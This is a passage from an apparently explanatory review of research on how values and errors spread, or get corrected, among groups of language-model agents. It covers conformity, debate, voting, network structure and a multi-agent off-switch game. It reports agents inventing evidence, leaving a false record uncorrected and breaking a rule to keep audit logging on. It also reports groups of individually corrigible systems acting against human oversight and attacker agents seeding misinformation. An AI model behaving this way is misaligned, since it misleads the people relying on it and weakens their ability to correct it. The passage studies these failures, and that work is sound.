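Okawa also found large differences between models. DeepSeek's model conformed most, while the fitted pull toward the majority was negative for the GPT models on the gender task, which would mean they leaned away from it. In groups of three agents, mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek weakened the consensus. The final value of m ranged from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups and from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups. Mixing may help less when models already agree on an opinion, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of the models they tested tended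 to lean the same way.

### When the group reverses its members

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured what an agent prefers before it interacts with any others. In their naming game, software repeatedly drew two agents at random from the group, and each tried to pick the same word as the other from two options. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and knew nothing about the rest of the group. All agents started with an empty memory, so at first they had no majority to follow.

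The researchers used four models and eleven word pairs with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Because an agent with this memory can be in only 1,365 states, they recorded each model's word probabilities in every state and simulated large groups from those records. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that agents already had, or create one where they had none. For the pair "her" and "his", single agents had nearly identical tendencies across the four models, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

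Group size also changed the result. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", single agents were neutral. The share of runs that settled on "African" was 59.9 percent with three agents, 72.0 percent with ten, 98.1 percent with 100 and practically 100 percent with 1,000. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing three GPT-4o agents could therefore have missed how consistently 1,000 would settle on "African", and testing one Llama agent could have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

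Small groups are unpredictable because a few early matches can fill most memories with the same word. In a large group, these chance matches cancel out, and the models' systematic response to their memories determines the outcome. The group size at which this happens ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to around 10,000 for another. For two of the word pairs, large Llama groups did not settle on one word.

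How far this result generalizes depends partly on the reward. These agents earned points for agreeing, and neither word was better than the other, so they lost nothing by giving up a preference. Flint and colleagues say that their notion of bias is specific to the coordination game and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. Group size had a similar effect when agents added short justifications, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

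Other evidence on group size is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues varied the length of their list from 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority pull stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to fall. If anything, this makes large groups easier to trap. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports conformity of 55 to 65 percent in groups of 10 to 40 agents, with no trend by group size. However, its prompts told the agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", which could easily hide an effect of group size.

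### Conventions that win by luck

A group can even reach agreement with no reward, no prior preference and no extra weight given to majorities. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 name an object using meaningless five-letter strings. One agent produced a label, and another added it to a memory of the last ten labels it had observed. The prompt contained no preference for any label and no instruction to agree, but the groups still tended to converge on one label.

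Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, after the genetic drift by which a gene variant that gives no advantage can take over a small population. It arises because an agent that is undecided between two labels can send only one. If two agents are evenly split and the listener moves a fifth of the way towards whichever label it hears, one message raises its chance of using that label from 50 to 60 percent. The listener is then more likely to pass the same label on. If agents could send their probabilities for both labels instead, an evenly split group would stay evenly split.

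In groups of 2 to 32 agents, the number of exchanges needed for consensus grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the theory predicts. Doubling a group therefore about doubled the exchanges per agent. The drift was slower in larger groups because each message affected a smaller share of the agents.

Slower drift gives weak biases time to act. Tanaka also had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat". With eight agents, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, "Cat" won consistently. If ε is a small tilt in favour of one label and α is how far a listener moves towards each message, the favoured label wins from an even start with a chance of about

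1/(1 + e^(−Nε/α))

With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the favoured label wins about 60 percent of the time among eight agents and almost always among 800. Bias overtakes luck as the main influence on the outcome at around α/ε agents, which is 20 here.

The theory also gives the odds for a label that starts with a single agent. If agents simply copy what they hear, without preference, a label's chance of winning equals its starting share, so one dissenter prevails in one of eight runs in a group of eight and in one of 800 in a group of 800. With the small tilt from the example above, Tanaka's approximation puts the dissenter's chance at 17 percent in the small group and still nearly 10 percent in the large one. A slight leaning in the model can matter far more than group size. Tanaka's experiments did not test this case, because their agents all began with empty memories and had no established convention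 to overturn.

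## The view that peers correct one another

The equation of De Marzo and colleagues implies that the conformity that lets a majority spread an opinion can also draw a lone deviant back. If most members of a group have sound values, conformity helps preserve those values.

Two other reasons to expect correction are that agents make different mistakes, so one may be right where another is wrong, and that they read one another's reasoning, so a bad argument has to survive criticism. Agents have occasionally persuaded a carrier to give up its belief.

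### What a vote can fix

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. With 25 such agents, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to about 32 percent with five agents and about 15 percent with 25.

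Those last figures assume only one wrong answer. If the mistaken agents split evenly among three wrong answers, the right one is still the most popular at 40 percent, and a group of five chooses it about 51 percent of the time when a coin toss settles ties. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the most likely answer becomes almost certain to win as the number of independent agents grows, even if fewer than half of them would give it.

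The gain depends on the agents making their errors independently. Five agents that always err together are right 70 percent of the time, the same as one agent. If they always give the same answer as each other on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the vote is right about 77 percent of the time.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes because they have the same weights, and so the same gaps and misconceptions from training. They differ only in their contexts and in the random choice of words. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o at the lowest temperature, and all five gave the same answer to 3,852 of them. A single copy scored 75.1 percent, and the vote of all five scored 76.2 percent. Five independent agents, each as accurate as the single copy, would have scored about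 90 percent by voting.

Using different models helps peers correct one another, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

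Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found more room for correction. They had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's work. A perfect referee, who always sided with whichever model was right, would have removed 18 to 77 percent of the better model's mistakes. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had got wrong, where no referee could help.

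Shared weights may matter less if a message causes the change in values. A message that reaches one agent alters only that agent's context, so the other four copies still judge by their original values. Peers are therefore probably better at correcting a value that one agent picked up in conversation than a fault that all of them acquired in training.

### Debate round by round

In multi-agent debate, agents read and criticise one another's answers before settling on one. Du, Li and colleagues set out the standard procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), mostly using three copies of ChatGPT. Each agent first answers alone. The software then pastes the other agents' answers and reasoning into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. After a few rounds, the agents usually agree.

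In one of their examples, two agents calculate how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses at the rubies and arrives at 225 gems. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent corrects the rubies, miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, it answers 595.

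Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent started out wrong but the group ended up right, which a vote on the first answers could not achieve. On arithmetic, a single agent scored 67.0 percent, a vote 69.0 percent and debate 81.8 percent. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 77, 81 and 85 percent, but each had a margin of error of about four points. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

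Researchers who later compared debate with voting attributed more of the improvement to voting. Choi and colleagues ran groups of five agents on seven tests. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of debate 73.8 percent and a vote without debate 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. On arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had seen a large gain from debate, Qwen agents scored 99 percent by voting. When all five read one another's answers, they scored 76 percent after two rounds of debate and 67 percent after three. Debate did slightly better than voting on some tests, including medical questions with Qwen.

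### Why debate may leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. An agent has a weight for each possible answer, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Take an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that it is right 60 percent of the time. It reads the answer of a peer that is also right 60 percent of the time. If the peer is right, the agent's chance of being right rises to 4/6. If the peer is wrong, it falls to 3/6. The expected chance after the exchange is

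0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

which is where the agent began. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A particular debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates the two cancel out.

The theorem assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. It also assumes that agents count answers and give no extra weight to good reasons. If right answers tended to come with better arguments and agents noticed, average accuracy would rise, so the theorem cannot rule out correction by argument. The agents' measured average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, which is stronger evidence against such correction.

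The researchers also tested how much a bias towards the truth would help. When the software let any agent that had once given the right answer keep it, the Qwen groups averaged 82 to 84 percent, but this required the answer key. When agents leaned towards the previous round's majority instead, the groups did better than in ordinary debate but averaged slightly less than a plain vote.

Hao and colleagues found that individual agents benefit from their peers. Among agents that started out wrong and had at least one correct peer, 33 percent adopted a correct answer, while 24 percent of agents that started out right adopted a wrong one. Both figures are adjusted for how many peers supported each agent's first answer. Agents benefited most when a majority of their peers were correct. When the researchers chose the peers' answers, agents were right 14 percent of the time with one correct peer out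 of four and 89 percent of the time with three.

Debate still made the group as a whole no more accurate than having each agent reconsider alone. When agents reconsidered a disputed question alone, 37 percent of their answers changed. A vote after this scored 77.35 percent, and so did a vote after the agents had read one another's full reasoning, which used 57 percent more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected the group's answer to 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. One problem was that about half of the agents that were wrong, and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, had no peer with the right answer.

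### When debate makes answers worse

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from three small models of unequal ability and had each group debate the questions in three tests. In 21 of the 30 cases, the group's vote was less accurate after debate than before, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. On common-sense questions, all ten groups got worse. On general knowledge, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent.

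A majority of stronger models did not guarantee protection. The accuracy of a group with two agents running on GPT-4o-mini and one on Mistral fell from 82.8 to 80.8 percent on general knowledge, though a drop of that size could be chance. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up correct answers and tended to agree with flawed reasoning rather than challenge it. Correction thus depends on how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong (its resistance) and how often it accepts a correct answer from a peer (its receptivity).

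The rules of the debate matter too. When Chen and colleagues had agents seek consensus, strong agents abandoned correct judgements to agree with weaker agents. When agents competed to convince a judge, they made overconfident claims and invented evidence. On average across six pairs of models, a collaborative version did better than the stronger agent alone. In this version, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to supply evidence that the other had missed and to look for weaknesses in its own claims. Software checked that the agents' quotations were exact, and a judge then read the whole exchange, including any remaining disagreement.

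This is the best evidence here that peers can correct one another through discussion. It also suggests that correction works best when agents can check claims against something outside the debate.

### Correction needs a reference point

A change in an agent's values counts as a correction only relative to some reference point, such as the agent's earlier values, its instructions or what its developer intended. The same change can be a correction relative to one of these but not another. This differs from arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of what the agents think.

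Whether peers have corrected an agent depends on the score it is compared with. Suppose an agent scores 6 out of 10 on honesty, a message lowers its score to 4, and its peers then raise it to 8. Compared with its original score, the agent was two points too low before its peers intervened and is two points too high afterwards, so they have brought it no closer. If its developer wanted a 9, they have reduced the gap from five points to one.

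Instructions can also conflict with an agent's earlier values. The shop might rewrite agent B's system prompt to put speed ahead of checking small refunds. Peers that persuade B to go back to checking every refund would restore its old values but undermine its new instructions. The majority's opinion is a poor reference point for correction, because every agent that gave in to a majority would count as corrected, whatever the majority believed.

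Choi and colleagues included one task closer to values, in which agents labelled answers for helpfulness and harmlessness and the researchers compared the labels with human preferences. Accuracy was between 44 and 54 percent for a single agent, voting and every form of debate. The models were small, so the result may reflect their limited ability, but it gives no reason to assume that methods that work on arithmetic also work on values.

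### One cooperative agent among others

An agent with good values might also improve peers that never had them. *Alignment Propagation*, which Zheng, Hsing and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, reported that a single agent trained to cooperate could more than double cooperation in its group. Their full paper, *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments in detail.

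Two teams of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, the members of each team discuss their choice one after another, then vote to cooperate or defect. In a standard round, both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. A team always scores more in a single round by defecting, but the teams' combined score is highest if both keep cooperating.

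The researchers trained a Qwen3-14B agent on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion from a stronger model. Teams with no trained agent cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. One trained agent among four untrained teammates raised this to 62.2 percent, and a fully trained team reached 95.6 percent. The trained agent also raised cooperation among agents running on Llama and, less reliably, Mistral.

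Much of the cooperation seems to have depended on the trained agents' arguments. When a single trained agent could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent. With four trained agents, the same restriction cut cooperation from 98 to 50 percent. The second drop cannot be due only to unpersuaded teammates, because four trained agents can outvote one teammate. The restriction must also have changed how the trained agents or the opposing team voted, so the test does not cleanly isolate the effect of persuasion.

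The effect may not last without the trained agent. The software deleted each round's discussion and kept only the result, so the agent had to argue its case again each round. When the researchers replaced the trained agents with untrained ones after cooperation had become stable, the norm did not fully persist. This seems to be stronger evidence that a persuasive teammate changed the votes than that it changed the other agents' values.

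The team's other headline result comes from a simulated world where agents trade sugar and spice to survive. Trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 percent of interactions, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained agents. The full paper compares a population in which all 100 agents were trained with one in which none were, so the result shows that the training carried over to a new setting but gives little evidence about influence between agents. For mixed populations, Zheng and colleagues report that about half of the agents had to be trained to shift a group that negotiated in pairs, compared with a fifth in open discussion.

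Here too, whether the trained agent corrected its team depends on the reference point. It did by the standard of the researchers, who wanted cooperation, but measured against the team's earlier behaviour, the trained agent was the deviant and its teammates drifted. The training taught the agent to persuade, and that skill could presumably spread a worse norm just as well.

### When adding aligned agents seems to backfire

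In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports the opposite effect in some groups and calls it "alignment backfire". He ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages across four studies. In each simulation, ten agents spend 15 turns in a residential facility where an authority figure makes increasingly coercive and sexual demands. Some of the agents are prompted to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. In these studies, "aligned" means only that an agent has this prompt.

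Fukui scored each group by counting keywords. Sexual content and private monologue raised the score, protective language lowered it, and a higher score meant a worse outcome. In English, the average fell from 1.27 with no aligned agents to −1.22 with ten. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Both comparisons used Llama 3.3 70B, with 15 simulations for each average.

His explanation is that protective language took different forms in the two languages. In Japanese, about 89 percent of it appealed to group harmony without naming a victim or a wrong. In English, 41 percent did, and agents more often defended a particular person. But the Japanese figure was just as high with no aligned agents, so the prompt did not produce this style of speech.

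Behaviour may not have become worse. Japanese groups in which every agent was aligned produced more protective language than groups with no aligned agents, and they refused an order to stay silent more often (74 percent compared with 52 percent). Protective language lowers the score, so the score's rise must have come from private monologue or sexual keywords. An agent that objects to a sexual demand by describing it could add to the keyword count.

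The study also provides little evidence that aligned agents made their peers worse. In Japanese groups with five aligned agents, those agents averaged 0.28 and the other five averaged −0.71. The rise in the group's score may come only from what the aligned agents wrote. Hsing and colleagues tested influence more directly by recording changes in untrained teammates' votes.

The backfire did not appear in Japanese groups running on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B, so among the models tested it was specific to Llama. This comparison is uncertain because each condition had only ten simulations and the prompt did not increase protective language in the other two models as intended. The original Japanese result also came from an exploratory study without preregistered hypotheses. Across the 16 languages, the aligned prompt improved the score in eight and had no effect or made it worse in the other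 eight. These results support testing safety prompts in more than one language, but they are weak evidence that good agents make the agents around them behave worse.

### A false record that no agent corrected

Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal simulation by the blogger Rohit Krishnan in which peers failed to correct an error even though the truth was available. Five agents with separate roles in operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk ran a fictional service company after an outage at a medical customer. A clock in the company's billing system determined whether the outage had lasted long enough for the customer's case to go to credit and review.

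The finance agent described the problem without mentioning a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent built on that account and also left out the decision, and the operations agent updated the work order to match. In about the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened. They wrote five more reports without correcting the record, and the billing clock remained wrongly stopped. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift this way.

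This anecdote shows that the failure can happen, but the post gives no failure rate, and Krishnan tried several scenarios before he found one that produced it. Teams tended to stay accurate when the important evidence was visible early, or when all the agents could read the same document. The failure appeared when each agent saw a different part of the company and built on what another had written.

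## The view that the outcome depends on how agents are connected

Whether Krishnan's teams kept an accurate record depended partly on what each agent could read. On the fourth view, whether a group amplifies or corrects a change in values likewise depends on which agents read one another's output, as well as on which value is involved and which model runs the agents.

Suppose the refund shop has six agents, and one of them comes to prefer speed to accuracy. If that agent assigns the work, the other five read its messages all day, but if it only files closed cases, they may never read anything it writes. Testing each agent separately would give the same scores in either case.

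### Safe members, unsafe group

This view rests on a more general claim that a group of agents need not share the safety properties of its members. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that a group can lack a property that every member has, and can have one that no member has. He quotes an earlier warning by Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), about dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual agent has. This can happen most easily through division of labour, when several agents each do a harmless-looking part of a job that any one of them would refuse as a whole.

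Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, apply the claim to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. They build on a game with one agent, which can act, switch itself off or wait for a person to decide. Suppose the agent thinks its action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who knows the true value and blocks harmful actions is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so an agent that is unsure what people want does best by waiting.

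The agent has less incentive to wait for the person's decision if the person makes mistakes. When the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2k), where k measures how erratically the person decides. With σ = 4 and k = 2, it waits if μ lies between −4 and 4, and otherwise trusts its own judgement.

A second agent can change the calculation even when the first agent's preferences stay the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system's payoff depends on what the other does:

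| This system's choice | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system counts as corrigible by itself, because waiting is better than acting when the other system is off. But if the other system acts, acting is better than waiting. The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither system gains by changing its choice alone. Either both wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each.

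Agrawal and colleagues call the group incorrigible because the worse outcome is stable, but stability doesn't make it likely. With these payoffs, a system that expects the other either to act or to wait should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The payoffs are also invented. Still, the danger exists even though neither system's values have drifted.

The published paper proves that individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. The researchers call this result "knife-edge" because group failures appear in several cases where the joint value isn't that sum. Exact addition must be rare in practice. For example, two agents that refund the same customer spend twice the money to settle one complaint. But the earlier version shows that if all parties share the same payoff and the person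 always picks the best option, waiting is never worse than acting, however the actions combine. The group failures in the theory therefore require a fallible supervisor or conflicting interests, as with the two countries.

### How far an agent follows what it reads

For values themselves, the most direct evidence comes from *ValueFlow*. Liu and colleagues combine its questionnaire, which scores 56 values from 0 to 10, with a controlled disturbance. A target agent reads five other agents' answers to a question and then gives its own. Prompts make some of the five take an extreme position, for example by telling them that they very much dislike equal opportunity. The researchers vary the strength of this push over eleven settings and compare the target's score y with the average score x of the answers it read. The points lie roughly on a straight line:

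y = s·x + c

The slope s is the target's peer sensitivity. If the average of its peers' answers drops from 8 to 4 and the target's score drops from 8 to 6, s is 0.5. An agent with s = 0 ignores its peers, and one with s = 1 moves as far as their average does.

Averaged over all 56 values, s was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. It varied more across values than across models. In Qwen3-8B, the most movable values were preserving one's public image (1.05), detachment from worldly concerns (0.99) and curiosity (0.89). True friendship, self-discipline and social power were among the least movable.

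The slope averaged 0.45 for values concerned with other people and nature, and between 0.60 and 0.62 for the three other broad groups. Liu and colleagues conclude that widely shared, prosocial values resist peer influence better. That can't be the whole explanation, because pleasure and enjoying life, which are hardly prosocial, averaged only 0.42. A low slope also shows only that an answer is stable, so an agent that firmly endorsed cheating customers would have one too.

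The honesty results depended heavily on the model. The answers that GPT-4o read accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in its honesty score, compared with 62 percent for Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues interpret such poor fits mostly as a sign that a model barely responds to what it reads. If so, peers could influence Qwen3-8B's honesty but hardly affect GPT-4o's.

Sensitivity also rose when the peers expressed the same value in different ways. In one condition, all five answered from the same background, and in the other, each had its own country and speciality. The varied answers moved the target more, although the average score was about the same in both conditions. An agent might have good reason to trust five different-sounding answers more than five near-copies, since they look more independent. These answers weren't independent, because the experimenters had prompted all five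 peers to take the same side.

Some of the effect comes from tone. In a test on ten values, peers that sounded confident but took no position moved the target's score over a range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 points for peers that argued for or against the value. By this estimate, about two thirds of the movement came from what the peers said about the value. The test doesn't separate the effect of their reasons from the effect of their holding the position.

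The prompt probably made agents seem easier to sway than they would be in real work. The target agent had to examine the other agents' solutions and give an "updated answer", but it saw no earlier answer of its own. The slope therefore measures how much peers influence a new answer, which may differ from how easily an agent abandons a value it has already acted on. Slopes were generally lower when the prompt told the agent to put its own stance first. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores measure only the values that agents express.

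### Fading and persistence

Liu and colleagues arranged Qwen3-8B agents in layers of five to see what happens over several steps. Each agent read every answer from the layer before it, and only the first layer received the push. A value with s = 0.98 stayed shifted from layer to layer. The shift faded for a value with s = 0.59, and a value with s = 0.28 soon returned to near its usual score.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. If each layer passes on a fraction s of the deviation, then sᵏ of it remains after k layers. After five layers, about 90 percent remains if s = 0.98, 7 percent if s = 0.59, and 0.2 percent if s = 0.28.

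This assumes that the source speaks once and falls silent. A compromised agent in a real group may go on writing. Suppose every ordinary agent reads five messages per round, one from a source that never changes its position and four from agents like itself. If the source deviates by D and the others currently deviate by d, their next deviation is s(0.8d + 0.2D). It stops changing when

d = 0.2s·D / (1 − 0.8s)

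| Peer sensitivity s | Left after five layers if the source speaks once | Long-run deviation if the source keeps speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.59 | 7% | 22% |
| 0.28 | 0.2% | 7% |

A persistent source therefore matters most for the middling values. Their deviation would vanish within a few steps without the source, but with it the whole group ends up more than a fifth of the way to the source's position.

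In both versions, a deviation can grow beyond its source only if s is greater than one. Liu and colleagues' highest estimate for Qwen3-8B is 1.05, for public image, with a margin of error from 0.73 to 1.44, so their data don't establish that a deviation in any value would grow. The majority model of De Marzo and colleagues differs because the slope of its curve can exceed one near an even split. The calculation assumes that s is the same at every layer, that small deviations follow the same line as large ones, and that agents have no memory.

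This view fails in one of Liu and colleagues' own tests. Three Qwen3-8B agents wrote an opinion piece, with a planner outlining it, a drafter writing the text and a reviser polishing it. Only the planner's system prompt contained the value, either detachment or national security. A judge model scored each stage from 1 to 7. Over 36 runs, outlines and texts from groups with a normal planner scored 3 or 4, while those from groups with a planner given the value scored between 6.89 and 7 at every stage.

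For national security, s was 0.81, so two further steps should have left about two thirds of the deviation, but all of it remained. This is probably because a drafter is supposed to follow the outline, and the researchers told the reviser not to add new claims. These agents may have passed the value on without adopting it, but readers of the finished article would get the same slant either way.

### Who reads whom

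Liu and colleagues measure the effect of a network by pushing one agent and dividing the average shift among the final agents by the size of the push. For example, if the push is from 8 towards 0 and three final agents shift by 1, 0 and 2 points, the average shift is 1 point and the measure is 1/8, or 0.125.

One experiment connected Qwen3-8B agents in a chain, a tree, a star (one hub connected to all the others), a densely connected mesh and two layered networks. In the mesh, the final agents moved on average 21 percent as far as the pushed agent actually moved. The average was 16 percent in the chain, 13 percent in the star and 11 percent in the tree. The tree's low figure is weak evidence about trees in general, because the tree had only four agents, while the mesh, chain and star had six each.

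Comparisons within each network are more informative. A push had more effect when more of the final agents were downstream of it and when it hit a central agent rather than one at the edge. It had less effect on an agent that read many unaffected peers, because their answers diluted it. These are sensible rules of thumb, but a formula that combined them with the agents' peer sensitivity explained only 12 percent of the variation across 144 combinations of value, network and position. The formula did fairly well for the mesh and chain, but its predictions for the star tended to be in the wrong direction.

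The averages can also understate the risk. In a separate set of 60 combinations, the most affected final agent typically moved 2.4 times as far as the average one, and in a quarter of the combinations it moved by more than 30 percent of the push. If that agent is the one that approves refunds, the group's average is a poor guide to how much refund decisions could change.

Research on this question began with false facts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, concluded that highly connected networks are more vulnerable to an attacker and that a greater average distance from the attacker makes a network safer. They ran groups of six agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, with one agent instructed to spread wrong answers. The accuracy of the five honest agents changed as follows between their first answers and the tenth round, according to the version that Yu and colleagues published in 2025:

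| Network | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Cycle | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Star | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
| Complete (every agent reads every other) | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

The chain's results fit both conclusions, at least on facts and common sense, but the complete network's do not. The complete network links every pair of agents, so every honest agent is one step from the attacker, yet it lost much less accuracy on facts than the star and had the best final score in mathematics. The attacker's influence may be diluted there, because each honest agent also reads four other honest agents. But adding honest agents did not make the star safer, and its accuracy fell slightly as it grew.

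The type of content also mattered. Misinformation spread through all these networks, but Yu and colleagues report that the agents jointly resisted an attacker that pushed prejudice or harmful material. They attribute this partly to the safety training of the individual models, which would mean that a network can spread only content that its agents accept.

A newer study, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), supports that reading. It tested whether groups of agents, each with an orchestrator directing several specialists, would carry out harmful tasks. With Qwen3-VL, a star completed 37 percent of the harmful tasks, compared with 20 to 21 percent for a chain or mesh. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the mesh was the riskiest at 36 percent. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3 percent. The tasks measured resistance to misuse, so the results are not direct evidence about drift,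 but they do count against any universal ranking of networks. The researchers had expected the effects to at least point in the same direction across settings, and say they cannot fully explain why they didn't.

### Removing messages to find the cause

A diagram of who reads whom shows which messages could have influenced a decision. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) tested which of them did by removing messages from an agent's context and having the agent decide again.

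His method first measures how strongly a set of messages makes the model favour an action over its alternative. A message is necessary to the extent that removing it alone lowers this support, and sufficient to the extent that it raises support when it is the only message present. Suppose two colleagues each tell agent B that finance has waived the second check. If either message alone would convince B, both are sufficient and neither is necessary, so an investigator who deleted them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. If B instead needs one message saying that finance can waive the check and another saying that it has, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

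The software scores every message in both ways, picks at most eight suspect messages and tests every combination of them. It then selects the smallest group whose removal cuts the support the messages had added by at least 70 percent. In the main experiments, the deciding agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B and decided 20 times with each version of the context.

Chidichimo first planted the decisive messages himself, in 2,520 conversations about tasks such as backups and payments. In the 1,670 conversations where these messages pushed the model towards breaking a rule, the model broke it 93 percent of the time with the full context and 6 percent of the time after the selected removals. Removing the same number of messages at random only lowered the rate to 88 percent, so a shorter context does not explain the drop. Removing only the most necessary message lowered the rate to 45 percent overall, but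 the rate was still 99 percent when three interchangeable messages supported the violation.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote their own messages while deploying software under a rule to keep audit logging on. They broke the rule in 503 of 2,400 decisions, and 485 of these qualified for analysis. The removals cut violations from 98 to 9 percent and raised correct decisions about whether to deploy from 20 to 79 percent. The supporting messages were redundant in 61 percent of cases, and only 5 percent of cases depended on messages that had to appear together. In a similar task about approving requests, the agents broke no rules in 1,800 decisions, so the violation rate depended heavily on the setting.

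A third test used agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2 that had accepted a false claim that a colleague was travelling. When asked again with the full conversation, they repeated the claim in 58 percent of answers, compared with 2 percent after the method's removals. Removing only the most necessary message lowered the rate to 50 percent, and removing messages at random lowered it to 41 percent. But the method deleted about half of each conversation, an average of 8.2 messages out of 16.8, and a working team could rarely do without that much.

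In a well-connected group, an agent can hear the same view from several others, which makes the view harder to correct. Persuading one of them to retract it may have no effect. Reworded versions could be even harder to counter, since *ValueFlow* suggests that varied wording makes a view more influential.

The method finds what supports a decision, whether or not the decision is good. In recorded games of Among Us, where crewmates try to vote out hidden impostors, the removals reduced votes against a particular innocent player from 89 to 39 percent, but also reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92 to 54 percent. Using the method therefore first requires a separate judgement about which decisions need undoing.

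A strong model can also find the messages by reading the conversation. In the software task, removing everything that GPT-6 Astra identified as supporting the violation left the same 9 percent of violations. This removed twice as many messages as Chidichimo's method but restored correct decisions more often, in 89 percent of cases. Chidichimo works for and holds shares in Artificial Societies, the company that funded the study, so an independent replication would be valuable. He leaves the comparison of different networks to later work, so it is not yet known which arrangements of agents produce the most repetition.

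## Whether agents yield to reasons or to numbers

An agent that reads the same claim from four other agents may adopt it because one of them gave a convincing reason, or simply because four agents made it. If good reasons persuade agents and bad ones don't, discussion should favour sound views even when few agents hold them at first. Discussion instead strengthens whatever view is already common if agents are swayed by how many others hold it.

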